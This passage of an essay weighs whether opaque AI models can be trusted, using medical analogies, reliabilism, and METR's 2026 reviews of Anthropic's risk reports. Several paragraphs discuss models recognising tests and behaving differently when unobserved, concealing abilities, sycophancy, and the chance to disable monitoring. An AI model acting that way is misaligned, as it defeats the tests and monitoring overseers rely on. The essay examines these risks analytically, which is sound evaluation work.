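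An X-ray network fails in a new hospital because the images there happen to differ. A language model that can detect a test could behave well in every test and differently in use, however many tests the developer adds. Tests that a model recognises may still be useful, since Anthropic trains its models to behave the same way whether or not they are observed. But, as Cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

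Suppose an auditor discards the 43% of 3,000 tests that the model recognised as tests, and the model passed all of the remaining 1,710. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.18% instead of 0.1%. The auditor loses much more if the situations that matter most, such as an opportunity to disable the company's monitoring, are also the hardest to disguise. The model might recognise nearly all of those, and the auditor would then have almost no useful tests of the behaviour that worries people. A partial view inside the model is valuable in this case, even if the auditor can't use it to explain any single result, because it gives some indication of which tests to trust.

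### Medicines that nobody understood

The asthma rule is good evidence that understanding a model can reveal failures that tests miss. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the flaw, and nobody could send asthmatics home as an experiment. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit is a second example, since studying it showed that long lists would mislead the network before anyone had seen it fail on one.

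Neither case shows that understanding is the only way to predict failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often works without such understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on carefully observing what happened to patients. London thinks that demanding explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems over more accurate ones, to the detriment of patients.

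Medical explanations have also misled doctors. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s there were drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Doctors understood this part of the mechanism and inferred from it that the drugs would save lives. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

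One reply to London is that a drug trial assumes a stable population. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human bodies change little in 30 years, so an old trial is still informative. A classifier's inputs, however, change whenever a hospital buys a scanner or adopts a new code for missing heart rates. The model may change too. OpenAI's sycophantic update altered ChatGPT's behaviour for its users within two days.

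The reply weakens the analogy but does not defeat it, because drug trials have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Regulators respond by limiting what a drug is approved for and collecting reports of side effects once it is in use. A health authority could approve an X-ray network for particular scanners and groups of patients, require a new trial after each substantial change, and compare a sample of the network's results with later diagnoses.

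Such monitoring works only if the model's errors become known. A hospital usually finds out later whether a patient had pneumonia, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A model could therefore wrongly refuse everyone from one district even if every loan it approved was repaid. The bank could check by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, an experiment like London's trials, but it would have to accept the losses from any who defaulted.

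Philosophers have developed the idea behind London's examples into a general theory. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight in this way. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to survey. They call it computational reliabilism, and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

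- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** comparison of different models, to see whether a result depends on one model's particular assumptions.
- **History:** the record of successful and unsuccessful uses of the same methods.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of specialists in the subject and in simulation.

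None of these requires a person to follow every step, so the theory fits how scientists come to trust large simulations. It is harder to apply to a classifier. A climate simulation starts from equations that physicists have tested independently, but a network's rule comes only from its training data, so there are no stated equations to verify it against.

A reliabilist also has to specify which process is reliable and in what circumstances, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The pneumonia network was good at predicting which patients would die under the usual hospital treatment. The researchers meant to use it to predict which patients would die at home, and for asthmatics it was probably bad at that. Its record could not show which description of its task mattered. Working that out took knowledge of the data, which people can have without a readable model, but here the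 doctors supplied it only after a readable rule had made them think about asthma.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretable models as a means to other goals, such as justified results or freedom from discrimination, and that they should pursue those goals directly. For example, a hospital that wants to miss fewer cases of pneumonia should measure missed cases, and a bank that wants to avoid discrimination should compare approval rates and study how the records came about.

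This advice is sound where someone can make the relevant measurement. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest supports it, since the state alleged that the company had a readable scorecard and never tested for unequal effects. For the asthmatics sent home, nobody could make that measurement. The claim that only understanding reveals failures is therefore too strong, but people do need some knowledge of how a model's results arise where nobody can test it under the conditions of its use, or where a first failure there would be unacceptable.

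### People are opaque too

Hospitals rely on doctors even though nobody can read a doctor's neurons. Søgaard illustrates this with an imaginary doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses Eric with it, who has trouble breathing at night and bushy eyebrows. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her and complains to the health authorities, but they cannot find out whether he is right. Mary may not know either, since people often misreport the reasons for their own judgements.

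The network is easier to investigate than Mary. An engineer can print every step of its calculation, run it again on a picture of Eric with thinner eyebrows, and in principle keep a complete record of its training. Nobody can restore Mary to the state she was in before she saw Eric, and she may have forgotten most of her earlier patients. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

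If opacity made it impossible to establish reliability, no hospital could have good reason to trust Mary. Hospitals do have good reasons to trust most doctors, so the argument from opacity must be wrong or incomplete. A defender can reply that it leaves out how much people know about other people. Mary's errors are limited and follow familiar patterns. If she can recognise pneumonia in New York, she can almost certainly recognise it in Indiana, and she will not change her diagnosis because of a letter printed in the corner of the image. Examiners can learn from 200 questions how she is likely to handle thousands of other cases because they have long experience of which human abilities go together.

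It is unsafe to infer from a network's test results that it will be reliable in practice. A network can outperform specialists on a test and then fail because of a marking that no specialist would consider. Copies of a network also make the same mistakes. If three doctors each miss 5% of pneumonia cases and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case about once in 8,000 cases. If a network misses 5%, all of its copies will miss the same cases, including the copies used in other hospitals.

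The contrast is one of degree. Doctors who studied from the same textbook share its errors, and the loan officers who marked down applicants from certain districts may all have had the same prejudice. Accepting the reply also means accepting much of Søgaard's argument. Familiarity with how people fail justifies trust in Mary, and this is knowledge about her results that requires no access to her brain. In principle, people could become as familiar with how a type of network fails. But medical students today have much the same kind of brain as those of a century ago, while companies may replace a language model after a few months, before its users have learned where it fails.

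Researchers now have some knowledge of how opaque models work, since they can describe many neurons and trace some circuits. Whether this knowledge is enough depends on the question. It was enough for the bracket-counting network, but it is far from enough to predict everything a large language model might do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, faced the practical question of whether anyone can vouch for an opaque model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment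 that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably prevent harm.

Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking it has not overlooked such misalignment: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training of the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Taken alone, each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support the conclusion together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason, as with the separately written programs. Suppose each of three checks would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three miss it less than once in 100 times, but if the model passes each one by recognising a test, all three can miss it one time in five. The report's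 stated limitations include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more widespread than Anthropic believes and that behaviour changes suddenly as models grow.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted in October that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

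Most of the argument from opacity does not apply to this verdict, because judging that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe requires neither representative tests nor knowledge of how the model works. One or the other is needed to judge that a model will behave well in a situation it has never encountered, and METR was not satisfied that Anthropic had enough of either. Similarly, a bank can try out an opaque classifier if it lets the classifier decide only on loans of €50, because the bank could bear even the worst mistakes.

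The limits of a model's abilities also have to be established, and tests are less reliable for this. Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have needed a better prompt or concealed its ability. Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's capabilities with them. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic, and it had also seen the model misread detailed instructions and choose poor measures of success.

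In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found its evidence for a low risk from automated research inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because of later evaluations and experience with the model in use. A reliabilist would recognise this reasoning, which rests on a record of performance. However, that record came after the model's release, so it could not have justified releasing it. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over evaluation awareness, since alignment tests may be less informative if the model recognises them.

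Limited capability can also support a judgement of low risk only while the capability stays limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. If a later model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a reviewer will have to rely on the safeguards and on evidence about the model's behaviour, which METR's reviewers had found less convincing.

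Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and notice when an evaluator has been too lenient. This kind of transparency is possible even while the models remain opaque, just as scientists can check how a lithium trial was conducted without knowing why lithium works, as long as they can see the trial's data.
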